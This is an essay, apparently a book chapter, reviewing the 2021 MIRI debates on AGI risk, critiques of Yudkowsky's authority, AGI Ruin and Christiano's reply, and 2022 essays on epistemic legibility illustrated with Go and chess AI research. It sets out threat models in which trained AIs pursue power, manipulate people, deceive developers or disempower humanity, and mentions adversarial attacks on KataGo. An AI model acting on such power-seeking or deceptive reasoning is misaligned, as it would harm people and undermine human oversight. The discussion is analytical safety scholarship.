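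Although the logs were long, Yudkowsky deliberately left some things out of them. He thought that the first people to build AGI would have to use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example was an AI that melts all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI systems, but he said he had a different, safer action in mind, which he wouldn't name because it was also politically unacceptable. In a later conversation, Ngo asked him how likely an unforeseen "miracle" was to save humanity. Yudkowsky said he probably wouldn't publish a number if he had one, but then said it was below 10%.

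### Why a useful AI might be a dangerous one

Ngo hoped that AI systems could do much of the alignment research. He thought developers might build a system that understood the world better than people do but had little tendency to pursue goals in it, because it was trained to make predictions or answer questions. Yudkowsky replied that solving hard problems and pursuing outcomes have too much in common to separate so easily. He compared this to training a system to drive red cars. Developers might get it to refuse to drive blue cars, but they couldn't make it good at driving red ones without also making it able to drive blue ones.

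Yudkowsky thinks the two abilities share "consequentialism". He meant that a system predicts the results of its possible actions and picks one that leads to its goal, not the ethical view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. Shah summarised the resulting argument roughly as follows. Stopping careless developers from destroying the world takes an ambitious plan, and a system can make one only by forecasting consequences and finding ways round obstacles. Training selects for systems that make impressive plans, but it doesn't determine what the plans are meant to achieve. Since survival and power are useful for almost any goal, people should expect catastrophe by default.

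Ngo suggested having the AI state plans without carrying them out. Yudkowsky thought this would help little, because if people couldn't understand a plan powerful enough to save the world, carrying it out themselves could kill them too. Shah was more hopeful. He thought a plan would have to be quite complicated before the people following it failed to notice that it led to an outcome they didn't want, and that AI might do enough useful work before it could make plans that complicated.

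Ngo also asked whether Yudkowsky's model ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky said it ruled out very little, because a system might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by memorising a vast number of shallow patterns and searching widely among them. But if it understood mathematics as deeply as people do, he expected the same abilities to extend to manipulating people. A harmless theorem-prover would therefore count against his model only if someone showed that its understanding was deep, and he didn't say how to measure that.

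They had the same trouble with GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released in 2020. Ngo thought it was evidence that a system can reason without having many goals. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly shallow patterns and therefore showed little about systems that think deeply.

### Utility, and what it is a measure of

Expected utility theory puts this way of choosing into mathematics. Each possible outcome $o$ gets a number $u(o)$, its utility, which represents how much the chooser wants it. The expected utility of an action $a$ is

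$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,u(o),$$

and the chooser takes the action with the highest total. A 50% chance of something worth 10, and otherwise nothing, is better than a certain 4, because $0.5 \times 10 = 5$.

One argument for the theory is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay 10p for each improvement. Starting with juice, they pay for coffee, then tea, then juice again, and end up where they started but 30p poorer. When Ngo asked what a utility function applies to, Yudkowsky suggested working through a few dozen cases like this. A student would take choices that supposedly couldn't fit the theory and find a way to make whoever made them lose money.

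Ngo asked about someone who turns down money for the sake of honour. He said people often don't see ideas like honour, or the instinct not to kill, as steps towards any goal. Yudkowsky answered that people can have a consequentialist structure without being aware of it. He thought he could see within a few seconds how a piece of behaviour steered towards an outcome, while others recognised consequentialism only when somebody was consciously reasoning about results.

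That is possible, but it makes Ngo's question about what has utility more pressing. If an outcome can be the complete history of what someone does, then any behaviour maximises some utility function. A man who twitches at random maximises the function that assigns 1 to his exact sequence of twitches and 0 to every other. Even the drinker in the example might enjoy swapping drinks. The theory restricts what an agent will do only once someone has specified which outcomes matter to it. The danger Yudkowsky described comes from AIs that care about outcomes in the wider world, and the mathematics doesn't show that a trained system will care about those.

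### Asking for a prediction

Ngo asked what successful predictions anyone had made with the theory. Yudkowsky first cited the Apollo programme, because humans evolved on the savanna and later reached the moon. Ngo replied that he was asking for predictions. Yudkowsky then predicted that people want some things more than others, think some events more likely than others, and act accordingly. He said that if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they will look for another.

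Yudkowsky knew that these predictions sounded trivial, and compared them with evolutionary psychology's prediction that people will enjoy sex. He argued that a sceptic calls this common sense only because they have never wondered why animals don't care about rolling down hills instead. Ngo accepted that a good theory should explain familiar facts, but thought a deep one should also reveal something new that people could check. He found it strange that a theory with such strong implications for future AI predicted so little about the present.

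Yudkowsky was right that, in principle, how strongly a fact supports a theory depends on how much likelier the fact is if the theory is true than if it is false, and not on whether people knew the fact before the theory. Ngo worried that once people know what happened, they misjudge how likely the theory made it. Suppose a theory and its rival both really give each of ten independent events a 50% chance, so that the events support neither. A believer who later feels that the theory gave each event a 90% chance will multiply the odds by 1.8 ten times and conclude that the events favour the theory by about 357 to 1. Writing the prediction down beforehand prevents this mistake.

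Yudkowsky and Ngo gave an example later in the same conversation. Yudkowsky expected governments to respond badly to AGI, and cited American regulators who had stopped hospitals from using their own coronavirus tests. Ngo said one could as easily conclude that governments will restrict a new technology at enormous cost to avoid a small risk. Yudkowsky called this absurdly optimistic. Ngo replied that he wasn't forecasting it, only showing how selective the pessimistic reading was. When Ngo brought up the lockdowns, Yudkowsky said he hadn't foreseen them or even realised they were an option.

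Yudkowsky compared himself to someone lost in a forest who guesses which way is north, and who would be wrong to walk on as confidently as if he had a map. He didn't claim the certainty that a physicist has about perpetual motion, but he saw no point in repeatedly saying how much he would like a tested theory. He argued that, with only two major examples of general intelligence to learn from, natural selection and humans, people who refused to use an untested theory would rely on other untested theories without noticing. Ngo answered that he thought they were less lost than Yudkowsky did, so it mattered that the theory implying they were lost had weaknesses.

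The participants disagreed about what anyone may conclude from observations like these. Soares suggested that this was a crux, a consideration that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about it, but the discussion then moved on. The forum user no77e later complained in *no77e's shortform* that the participants hadn't used their own community's methods for finding cruxes, and that readers couldn't say precisely where the disagreements lay. This is a little harsh, since Ngo and Soares kept proposing cruxes. But Shah also wished they had spent more time on one of them, whether limited AI systems could do better alignment research than people.

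### Exercises that nobody had written

Yudkowsky thought the problem arose because most people in effective altruism had never used a simple, general idea to get correct answers in cases where it didn't obviously apply. When he said that consequentialism appears in many places, they heard something like "capitalism is responsible for everything", a claim people can make about any event. His own knowledge came largely from using such ideas, and he said that trying to convey its real source "feels doomed", because listeners would have to do homework exercises that he didn't know how to prescribe.

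This claim to tacit knowledge differs somewhat from Polanyi's, because Yudkowsky could state the theory but couldn't pass on the skill of seeing where it applies. A medical student can similarly know the textbook symptoms but fail to recognise them in a patient. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, commented that he relied heavily on the same skill and didn't know a quick way to teach it either. He suggested studying physics or economics and looking for applications unlike the usual ones. Wentworth's report makes it more likely that the skill exists, but two people who share a way of seeing can both be wrong. They also lack a check that medical students have, since a student can later find out what was wrong with the patient.

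Yudkowsky also mentioned a shortcut. If he were told that some exercises would change his mind, he said, he would see how and change it straight away. There is sound reasoning behind this, because a person's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later. Suppose that Ngo gives Yudkowsky's view 30%, and thinks that the exercises would leave him at either 90% or 10%. For his beliefs to be consistent, he must expect a 25% chance of ending up at 90%, since

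$$0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.3.$$

If Yudkowsky persuades Ngo that the chance is 50%, Ngo should adopt that estimate at once. But Ngo can't inspect exercises that don't exist, so his only reason to raise his estimate is trust in Yudkowsky. The shortcut saves time by replacing the argument with deference. It also assumes that the exercises convince people only when the view is correct, but months of practice in seeing one pattern everywhere might convince them whether or not it is correct.

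In a later conversation, Ngo asked how he and Yudkowsky should proceed, given that Yudkowsky thought it would be a mistake to explain his model of what separates humans from chimpanzees directly.

### Whether utility theory needs a Neptune

In the public discussion that followed, Yudkowsky said that Ngo was conflating two kinds of idea. Newton's theory of gravity describes how the world happens to be, and astronomers used it to predict an unknown planet, Neptune. Probability theory is a set of valid ways to reason, and nobody expects it to predict a new planet. When Yudkowsky had asked for a novel prediction made using probability theory, Ngo could offer only applications of the central limit theorem, a result about the averages of many random quantities. Yudkowsky replied that by that standard, every algorithm that uses expected utility would also count as a successful prediction, which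 seemed to make the standard far too easy to meet.

Yudkowsky thought utility theory was the same kind of thing as probability theory. He compared demanding impressive predictions from it to asking Newton to prove that calculus was powerful by showing some valuable object it had produced. He thought the proper question was how anyone knows that an advanced AI ends up close to the abstraction.

Given this comparison, the mathematics doesn't need to make predictions. If someone's preferences meet certain conditions of consistency, they choose as though they were maximising expected utility, and no experiment could refute that. But predictions are still needed from the claim that training will produce AIs that come close to meeting those conditions, care about outcomes in the wider world, and do so before weaker systems can be of much help. Each part of that claim could be false, as Newton's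 theory could have been. Yudkowsky concedes this in his own "proper question", which is a request for evidence.

Ngo replied that before asking whether AI would resemble the abstraction, he needed to know that the abstraction made sense, and at present it was in Yudkowsky's head and not in his own. When Yudkowsky told him that something was a prediction of consequentialism, Ngo couldn't tell whether it followed, much as he couldn't when the investor George Soros said that something was a prediction of his theory of "reflexivity". A full explanation would be the best remedy, but because that was so difficult, Ngo had asked for predictions instead, which, like bets, help to separate a well-defined idea from an evocative metaphor.

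This seems right, and it makes Ngo's demand less rigid than Hanson's 2008 rule that people should first test an abstraction on familiar subjects. Ngo would have accepted either a legible explanation or a track record. Without either, he had only Yudkowsky's word that the predictions followed.

Yudkowsky similarly complained that optimists kept their descriptions of AI abstract so that the details could change with the question. Someone who proposes an AI that "just helps humans" imagines it handing over designs for advanced nanotechnology when asked whether it is powerful, and giving a mathematician a hint when asked whether it is safe. He had applied the same test to Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who hoped to build safe systems by proving theorems about them, by asking what those theorems would be. So Yudkowsky also treated an inability to spell something out as a sign of a mistake,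 at least in other people.

Wentworth then gave the kind of prediction Ngo had asked for, about bacteria. A bacterium can often turn substance A into substance B and B back into A, using energy each time. If it uses its resources efficiently, it should be possible to assign values to A, B and energy so that the cell suppresses any reaction whose inputs are worth more than its outputs. Suppose A is worth 3, B is worth 5 and a unit of energy is worth 1. Turning A into B is worthwhile, because A and a unit of energy are worth 4 together and B is worth 5, but turning B into A is not. A cell that ran both reactions at once would waste energy, and no positive value for energy would fit its behaviour.

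Wentworth knew of no experimental results on this, so it was an advance prediction. A reader objected that he seemed able to explain away a failure, because he had said it would probably mean the cell was doing something useful that nobody had understood. Wentworth answered that this was also a prediction, and that it would count heavily against the theory if biologists examined the anomaly and found no such function. His example works because he said exactly which resources the cell values. A confirmed prediction would support the idea that evolution produces efficient users of resources, but it would fall far short of showing what a neural network will want.

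Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, wrote an essay, most of it quotation, on what Yudkowsky meant by "deep" knowledge. On his reading, someone with shallow knowledge extends a pattern without knowing its cause. A diner who has enjoyed the same dish twenty times can expect to enjoy it again, but won't know whether a new cook or supplier matters. Someone who knows why the dish is good can say which changes will spoil it. Deep knowledge rarely gives exact forecasts. Its main use is to rule things out, as thermodynamics rules out perpetual motion machines. Shimi thought this was why Yudkowsky kept explaining why plans would fail but rarely made predictions.

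Much of this came from things Yudkowsky had published in 2008 and 2013, so the idea was less unwritten than he had made it sound. But ruling things out is also a form of prediction. Thermodynamics earned its authority because many inventors tried to build perpetual motion machines and failed, and one working machine would seriously undermine it. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that his model ruled out very little. He said people could build almost any kind of mind safely if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, but he expected them to fail because they would have to get it right on the first dangerous try. That is partly a forecast about human competence, which expected utility theory can't provide.

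One reader of Shimi's essay was unpersuaded. Yudkowsky kept saying that he had done the homework, that others hadn't, and that he couldn't tell them what it was, which the reader thought amounted to "Trust me".

### Following a figure of authority

Shimi had been much less patient when MIRI published an earlier chat, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. In it, Yudkowsky named a few people whose work he respected, including Christiano, and described most of the rest of the field as "mostly fake or pointless or predictable". He said that people choose projects they know will succeed and lead to a publishable paper, and that this excludes all real research from the start. This is a stronger form of Akerlof's complaint about economics. Yudkowsky's evidence was that such papers taught him nothing he couldn't have said in advance, but he hadn't recorded what he would have said.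 After ten neutral results, a reader with a strong theory could easily feel that he had expected them all.

Shimi replied with what he called a rant. He said there was a taboo on criticising Yudkowsky and MIRI too strongly, and that he could break it only when annoyed. He repeatedly had to tell anxious newcomers that they could work on alignment without mastering decision theory. He wanted them to look for useful problems instead of following a "figure of authority". Yudkowsky and MIRI thought "prosaic" alignment, which works with roughly the methods developers already use to build AI, was almost hopeless. Shimi said nobody had given a good argument for this, and that people gave the view far more weight than the arguments deserved because Yudkowsky and MIRI had founded the field.

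He compared them to founders of cancer research who decide that no experiment on cells could lead to a cure and that only very advanced mathematics will do. When the mathematics proves too hard, they declare cancer incurable.

Ngo offered another analogy, in which Yudkowsky was worried about ageing and a crowd of people said they agreed with him but then proposed treatments for cancer. He also objected to Shimi's point that nearly every other researcher disagreed with MIRI. Ngo said that most machine-learning researchers thought alignment was easy or not a problem at all, and Shimi still wanted them to listen. Someone else pointed out that Ngo's figure of 95% for these researchers was too high, since 39% of the AI researchers who answered a 2016 survey had called the problem important. Other readers said that Yudkowsky had called success very unlikely, not impossible.

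Wentworth thought that Yudkowsky had already given his reasons. Yudkowsky had spent several years writing posts about how to think, largely so that others could reach such judgements themselves, and many of the people now asking for an argument hadn't read them. This may explain Yudkowsky's exasperation, but Wentworth agreed that the posts didn't contain a specific critique of prosaic alignment. Karnofsky had read most of them by 2012 and still couldn't tell which replies to his objections the institute would defend.

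Another commenter, Ben Pace, asked Shimi for an argument in turn, about how the work Shimi favoured would lead to success. Shimi disliked the question at first, but then said that the discussion had made him think properly about it, and that he had previously asked only whether researchers were making progress.

He later apologised at length. He said he had taken a remark he didn't understand as an accusation that researchers were knowingly faking their work, and had presented his frustrations as facts. He said he should have asked what was behind the remark, and that his aggression had made it more unpleasant for Yudkowsky and MIRI to explain their views, when he wanted them to explain more. He also clarified his complaint about authority, saying his real worry was that other people treated whatever MIRI said as very strong evidence without looking at the arguments.

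In this form, the complaint could be true even if Yudkowsky did nothing wrong, but it still needs evidence. Shimi's evidence was his conversations with newcomers and private messages from a couple of people who said they were annoyed too. Nobody had counted how many newcomers chose their research this way, or asked whether they had read the arguments first. From the outside, such newcomers look much like those who read the arguments and found them convincing.

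Years of deference could also make people reluctant to complain about it. A later commenter regretted Shimi's apology, calling it "an unhealthy obeisance". The commenter said Yudkowsky's writing often praised his own expertise and belittled other people's work in ways that seemed designed to raise his standing, so anger was a reasonable response, yet Shimi had ended up apologising for caring too much about status. They acknowledged that Yudkowsky's claims might still be true and that Shimi's first comment had faults.

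The apology is weak evidence of pressure. Shimi had come to think he had misread Yudkowsky's remark, so he retracted his interpretation, and Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, had publicly welcomed the criticism. But Shimi said he had needed to lose his temper before he could write it, so people who stayed calm may not have written their criticisms at all.

### Yudkowsky's list and Christiano's reply

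In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a numbered list of more than forty points on why he expected AGI to kill everyone. He wrote that he had tried several times to organise the list well and failed, because readers wanted different points answered first. He published a badly organised version because he thought it was better than nothing.

Near the end, Yudkowsky wrote that reading the list and agreeing with it wouldn't make anyone a core alignment researcher. A core researcher would need to be able to write it from scratch, without prompting, and that ability would make them his peer. He said he had reached these conclusions without waiting for someone else to argue him into them, and didn't know how to train others to do the same. He took it as a bad sign about the field that nobody else had written such a list during the years he was too busy to write one.

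Nobody can take this test now that the list is published, because anyone who writes it may have learned it from Yudkowsky. It is also hard to tell why nobody wrote it before he did. He allowed that others might have had the knowledge but not the ability to write it down, though he wasn't hopeful. They might also have thought such a list wasn't worth their time.

Christiano made roughly the same point later that month in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer*. He thought the list was mostly rhetoric and teaching, and that its selection of points reflected Yudkowsky's interests. Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, had published a report in December 2021 on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows. By his count, the report described at least ten difficulties as serious as the twenty or so technical ones in Yudkowsky's list, about half of which were also on that list.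 If he was right, other people had already written down a good part of what Yudkowsky said nobody else could write. A stranger can check this by comparing the two documents, but can't check a claim about who has the right cast of mind that way.

The rest of Christiano's reply was also a numbered list, beginning with points of agreement. He accepted that powerful AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, and that people would have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thought Yudkowsky often went from this to the much stronger claim that they could learn nothing useful from earlier experiments. He expected AI systems to help with alignment research before they became overwhelmingly dangerous, and thought that checking a proposed solution would usually be much easier than inventing one. More generally, he said that Yudkowsky raised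 many good considerations backed by clear arguments, but then asserted conclusions far more confidently than those arguments could support.

Researchers had disagreed about these questions in private for years. Publishing the debates didn't resolve them, but it let people who hadn't been present contribute. Wentworth supplied a prediction that Yudkowsky hadn't, Shimi found old explanations that Ngo could have used, and Christiano could say which inference he rejected without disputing the rest. When MIRI finished the series, it opened a page, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), where anyone could put questions to the participants.

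Readers can also check what people said in passing. In the chat that angered Shimi, Yudkowsky said that GPT-3 didn't scale with computing power the way game-playing programs such as MuZero did, and that he therefore expected AGI to look more like MuZero. The strongest AI systems of 2026 descend from language models like GPT-3, but he was partly right about what was missing. Developers now also train these systems by trial and error, as they trained MuZero, and the systems often do better with more time to work on a problem.

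The list didn't become a standard text that critics could answer in place of its author. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published on the website of their company, Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote that they wanted to engage with people who said their work would destroy the world. They complained that the AI safety community had no standard argument to respond to, only a central figure, Yudkowsky.

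## 2022: Should reasoning be easy to check, or can good judgement not be spelled out?

Part of the quarrel with Yudkowsky was about whether he had given an argument at all. Two essays from 2022 discussed the more general question of whether writers should make their reasoning easy for strangers to check. In February, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a blogger who tests the claims in nonfiction books, argued in *Epistemic Legibility* (2022) that they usually should. In June, Jan Kulveit answered that much good judgement can't be written out in a form others can easily check, and that some of the main disagreements about alignment depend on such judgement.

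### Easy to argue with

Before spending much time on a book, Van Nostrand would check a few of its claims. She came to value books that made this quick by showing which claims the conclusion depended on and how to test them. Her essay opens with the thesis that "being easy to argue with is a virtue, separate from being correct". To illustrate, she typed a random figure for England's GDP in 1700. If an author cited a named method and a set of tax records for it, the figure would be very legible but almost certainly wrong. "Historically, England was rich" may well be true, but it gives a critic nothing to check.

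She gave examples of all four combinations. Her true and legible example was the historian Bret Devereaux's argument that Sparta was unusually unequal even by ancient standards. He reported that Spartan magistrates declared war every year on the helots, Sparta's enslaved population, so that citizens could kill them without penalty. He cited ancient sources and noted that Athenian law treated killing a slave as murder. A reader can dispute a source, or accept them all and dispute the conclusion. Devereaux didn't argue that slavery is wrong. That seemed sensible to her for a modern audience, though it makes the essay useless against anyone who thinks slavery is acceptable.

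Her example of writing that is true but illegible is a short, poetic essay by Ray Arnold, who wrote that anyone who wants to coordinate thousands of people has "about five words". She agrees that a message must get simpler as its audience grows. But Arnold gave no evidence or reasoning, so someone who thinks the effect is much weaker has no argument to dispute, and arguing that the number is ten would miss the point.

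Van Nostrand's example of something false but legible is Carol Dweck's book *Mindset*, which favours praising children for effort over ability. Dweck described one experiment in enough detail for the blogger Scott Alexander to find its result hard to believe. A few words of praise had supposedly made the difference between a group in which 67% of children chose challenging goals and one in which 8% did. Van Nostrand objected instead that the experimenters told every child they had solved at least 80% of the problems they answered, whatever their real score. Neither objection shows that the result is false, but both critics could say exactly what bothered them.

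Her example of a false and illegible claim was early official advice on the coronavirus. The World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control said the virus couldn't be airborne because its particles were larger than 5 microns. In February 2021 she tried to find out where this belief came from and couldn't. A researcher eventually spent dozens or hundreds of hours on the question and concluded that the figure probably came from studies of tuberculosis, which has to get deeper into the lungs than most infections do. If the agencies had named their source, other people could have found the mistake much sooner.

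A text can also seem legible until somebody tries to check it. James C. Scott, from whom she took the word "legible", labelled his sources and claims carefully in *Against the Grain*, a history of the earliest states, so she expected it to be her easiest check yet. But when she looked up his date for the first walled state, she found a walled city 3,000 years older and realised that he had written three chapters without defining "state".

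### What a vague argument costs its critics

If someone states their reason for believing a claim, a critic can examine it. Otherwise, Van Nostrand wrote, the critic has to imagine every reason they might have, answer them all, and still risk missing the real one. Suppose there are five plausible reasons and each takes two hours to examine. The critic needs two hours if the author states the reason and ten if not, and even then the author can say that it was a sixth reason. Van Nostrand noticed the difference while writing her own essay. The passage on Dweck was easy to write, but in the passage on the coronavirus she kept worrying that a reader would produce a slightly different official statement.

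Critics may therefore leave vague arguments alone, as Van Nostrand says she often does. She calls the result a tax on legibility, since clear writers get more objections and have to spend time answering them. An onlooker who counts the objections will probably think the vague argument is stronger. Carlsmith, for example, gave critics six probabilities to challenge, but when he later raised his overall probability in a single sentence, he gave them nothing specific to dispute. Van Nostrand didn't try to measure this effect, and vague writers presumably face a disadvantage too, because some readers give up on them.

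She didn't want everything to be legible. Clear writing takes time, is often dull, and can help hostile readers. It can also kill what she calls butterfly ideas, which are half-formed and need protection until they can survive an argument. People may declare such an idea off limits to sharp criticism, but then they can't ask others to do much based on it. In her view, "this isn't legible to me" is always an acceptable reason not to engage. It becomes a criticism when the author wants people to act for reasons they can't check.

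Like Muehlhauser's reasoning transparency, her standard allows a gut feeling as long as the author labels it as one. When she had no source for a belief, she used to search online and link to the first article that agreed with her. She regrets this because discrediting the article wouldn't necessarily have changed her mind.

On LessWrong, a reader of *Epistemic Legibility* reported that writing legibly had shown them that some of their beliefs were weaker than they had realised. Another mentioned a blogger who cited dozens of papers in a post about the dangers of humidifiers, but still received complaints about not citing any. The complaints stopped once the blogger rewrote the post to open with concessions. So a legible argument may still fail because readers reject the conclusion before they look at the support for it.

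### Kulveit and the part of AlphaGo nobody can explain

In *Limits to Legibility*, a reply he described as "a gentle pushback", Kulveit (2022) asked readers to imagine demanding reasons from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo had roughly two parts. A tree search looked ahead through possible moves and replies, and anyone can follow it as a sequence of board positions. A neural network, which had learned from a huge number of games, estimated how promising a position was. Kulveit called this estimate a figurative "feeling", and said it was extremely hard to explain how it depended on particular past games. AlphaGo could therefore show part of its reasoning, "but not the most important part".

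Kulveit thinks human experts are similar. They can recite some of the steps, but their mastery often consists of something like a well-trained network that they can't inspect. He also thinks the mind often reaches conclusions by one process and produces justifications by another. He has sometimes noticed that one of his conclusions came mainly from the first process, even though he had since thought of a plausible argument for it. Refuting such an argument doesn't change the conclusion, because the conclusion never depended on it.

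He argued that a strong norm of legibility pressures people to invent more of these after-the-fact justifications. Programmers could easily modify AlphaGo to pick out a few lines of play that happened to agree with the network. An observer might find those lines convincing but learn very little about why the network rated the position as it did.

He also expected the norm to make people's judgement worse, just as a Go grandmaster would become a much weaker player if he tried to play the moves he could best justify. Psychologists have tested related claims in experiments, which are better evidence than this hypothetical example.

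His remaining worry was that people would give up a sound intuition because someone had refuted a poor defence of it. He illustrated this with a conversation about whether to teach someone Getting Things Done, a system for organising tasks. Person B feels it won't help. Pressed for a reason, B mentions some research from Twitter threads. Person A says those studies are weak, and B gives in.

Here B loses a belief that may have been right, whereas when the conclusion survives, the critic wastes effort on an argument that doesn't matter. Which failure happens depends largely on whether B realises that the studies were never the reason for the belief.

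In Kulveit's improved version of the conversation, B says the reason is hard to explain, but the feeling probably comes from meeting about a hundred people on courses for people who want to do good. B adds that similar feelings have proved right more than half of the time. Kulveit's remedy is that people may rely on a judgement they can't explain, but should say what experience trained it. He thinks people should use such judgements if they do better than explicit reasoning.

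B's answer is better, but "more than half" is hard to interpret unless we know how often such systems fail anyway. Suppose B's warnings come true 60% of the time. If 60% of people get nothing from the system, B can't tell who will benefit. If only 30% get nothing, a warning multiplies the odds of failure by 3.5. Failure may well be common. Van Nostrand once found 14 people who agreed to read a book on exercise and try to exercise more. Three reported back, and none of them said they were exercising more. Someone who knew nothing about the 14 could have predicted failure for all of them and had an excellent record.

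Van Nostrand and Kulveit agree more than the titles of their essays suggest. Van Nostrand accepts a gut feeling if the author labels it, and Kulveit wrote that people who already understood legibility in this way were probably safe. He also thought society would benefit from somewhat more transparent reasoning. His doubts were about people who already try hard to reason well, and about what happens once a community starts to admire legibility. Its members may take the advice to label their gut feelings as advice not to have any. This is a prediction, and neither author had evidence on how often it happens.

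### How well the comparison with Go holds

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the program, had a rating of 5,185. Its network alone, always playing the move it rated highest, had a rating of 3,055. On their scale, a player who is 200 points ahead wins 75% of games, or odds of 3:1. If the scale holds over a gap as wide as 2,130 points, the odds of the complete program beating its network alone would be about $3^{10.65}$, or 120,000, to one.

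The search relied on the network to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the resulting positions, so this doesn't make search the more important part. The network alone was also nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo, rated 3,144, that had beaten the European champion. So Kulveit is right that the opaque part can play very well by itself. His warning that AlphaGo would play worse if it spent more computing power on search and less on the network is less convincing. In AlphaGo Zero, the search called on the network at every new position, so more search also meant more use of the network. His footnote that AlphaZero's network plays without search is true only of the network by itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) explains that DeepMind's AlphaZero program did search.

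More important for alignment is where the network's "feeling" came from. AlphaGo Zero played against itself, searching before each move, and DeepMind adjusted the network to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Here $v$ is the network's estimate of who will win, and $z$ is who actually won. The network assigned probabilities $p$ to the possible moves, and the search produced its own probabilities, $\pi$. The last term discourages large values of the network's parameters, $\theta$. The network therefore learned to predict both the results of finished games and the results of explicit lookahead, which usually picked much stronger moves than the network did alone.

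Someone who has thought about AI risk for twenty years has had plenty of the first kind of training. They have followed many arguments to the end and may now sense quickly where a new one will lead. But they've had almost none of the second kind, at least for AI systems more capable than people. Similarly, if $z$ were missing from the formula, the network could still learn to anticipate the search, but nothing would connect the network or the search to who wins the game.

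By 2026, researchers had also made some progress in getting written explanations from chess networks. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, connected a chess network to a small language model. They first trained the connection on questions whose answers a program could verify, such as which pieces could give check. Then they had the model analyse the positions after its most promising moves, combine the analyses into one explanation, and learn from the result. After seven rounds, its estimated rating had risen from 1,782 to 2,697, close to the 2,730 of a typical grandmaster on the same online scale.

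So a program can give reasons and still play at about grandmaster level, although the network alone, which gives no reasons, plays at a near-superhuman level. The reasons are mostly of the kind Kulveit considered superficial. They describe the opponent's probable reply and what happens next. Bhaskar and colleagues tested the quality of the moves, how well the model solved puzzles and the coherence of its prose. A model could do well on all three without its explanation matching how the network had evaluated the position.

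A study of Go shows more directly how words and judgement can go wrong together. In *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026) tested a language model on the term "atari", which means a move that threatens to capture a group of stones on the next turn. They made 1,000 pairs of positions that differed in the placement of one stone, so that a move was atari in only one of them. The model labelled both positions correctly in 14.6% of pairs, and in 58.1% it called the move atari both times. Its win estimates seldom showed a clear preference between moves. When they did, and the move was bad and not atari, the model favoured the move 91% of the time if it had called the move atari and 50% if it hadn't. The label may not have caused the bad preference, since one misreading of the board could explain both. The paper also mentions earlier work in which a Go model chose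 appropriate moves but explained them inaccurately, which is the mismatch Kulveit described.

People can learn from a program that doesn't give its reasons in words. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) compared 1.3 million moves by Korean professional Go players with the moves an AI would have chosen. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, professionals could study its moves, but this seems to have brought no meaningful improvement. They improved after October 2017, when open-source programs let them see the expected replies to any move and the estimated chance of winning after it. By then they had also had more time to absorb the AI style of play, so the timing doesn't conclusively show that the programs caused the improvement.

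Still, this counts against Kulveit's low opinion of sample lines of play. He imagined a program choosing a few lines that support its verdict, but the professionals could choose their own. A chess player who commented on his essay does the same with puzzles, trying the move that seemed better and letting the program refute it. The program gives no explanation, so the player has to work out the general lesson. But a person who picks the questions is much harder to mislead than one who sees only selected examples.

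People have learned from DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero in a similar way. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), researchers located concepts inside AlphaZero's network, picked positions that illustrated each one, and gave them to four top grandmasters as puzzles. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmasters did better on new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each saw only 36 to 48 puzzles. The sample was tiny, and some of the gain may have come from practice, but the result fits the idea that people can learn a judgement from good examples even when nobody has put it into words.

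### Intuitions without a record of wins

Kulveit thought that some of the main cruxes in alignment lay beyond legible reasoning, at least for now. He wrote in *Limits to Legibility* that people who try to understand why Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree often find that the real difference is "taste", which affects how much weight each man gives an argument and how good or bad he thinks a possible future is. He compared a newcomer to a Go novice watching two grandmasters disagree about a position. The novice can't ask them to play it out because, in a sense, they are on the same side.

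One commenter objected that Go grandmasters have won many games. A novice can look up the results, and the grandmasters developed good intuition by playing those games. No alignment researcher has a similar record, because nobody has aligned an AI system much more capable than people. The commenter thought this was why people should turn their intuitions into arguments or predictions, which are among the few ways to check them.

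Kulveit answered that people can look at past research and at a person's general ability to reason. For example, he said Yudkowsky had made many good, non-trivial arguments about AI before almost anyone else. He admitted that checking this is harder than looking up a chess result, but thought it was roughly comparable to judging high-level mathematics or good philosophy.

That is a reasonable basis for listening to Yudkowsky, but it gives Kulveit's argument little support. Other people could recognise those contributions because Yudkowsky had written the arguments down, so his record consists of legible work. It also shows that he is good at finding considerations, but the "taste" in dispute is about how much weight to give them. A mathematician's record would be more informative, since other mathematicians have checked the proofs. Christiano has made important contributions too, so past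 contributions don't help a newcomer choose between the two men.

A player with a long record of wins can still judge badly in an unfamiliar situation. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to find weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their best attack tricked KataGo into letting its opponent capture a large ring of its stones. The attacking programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but lost to amateurs. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs. Letting KataGo examine 10 million positions before each move helped, but it still lost 72% of the time.

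KataGo had played an enormous number of games, but hardly any of them could have prepared it for this. Similarly, someone whose intuitions about how technology develops come from software or economics may be right for decades and then wrong about the first AI systems that can deceive their developers. Explicit reasoning isn't automatically safer, since KataGo's lookahead used the same faulty evaluations. But people were able to find the flaw because they could test KataGo in as many games as they liked.

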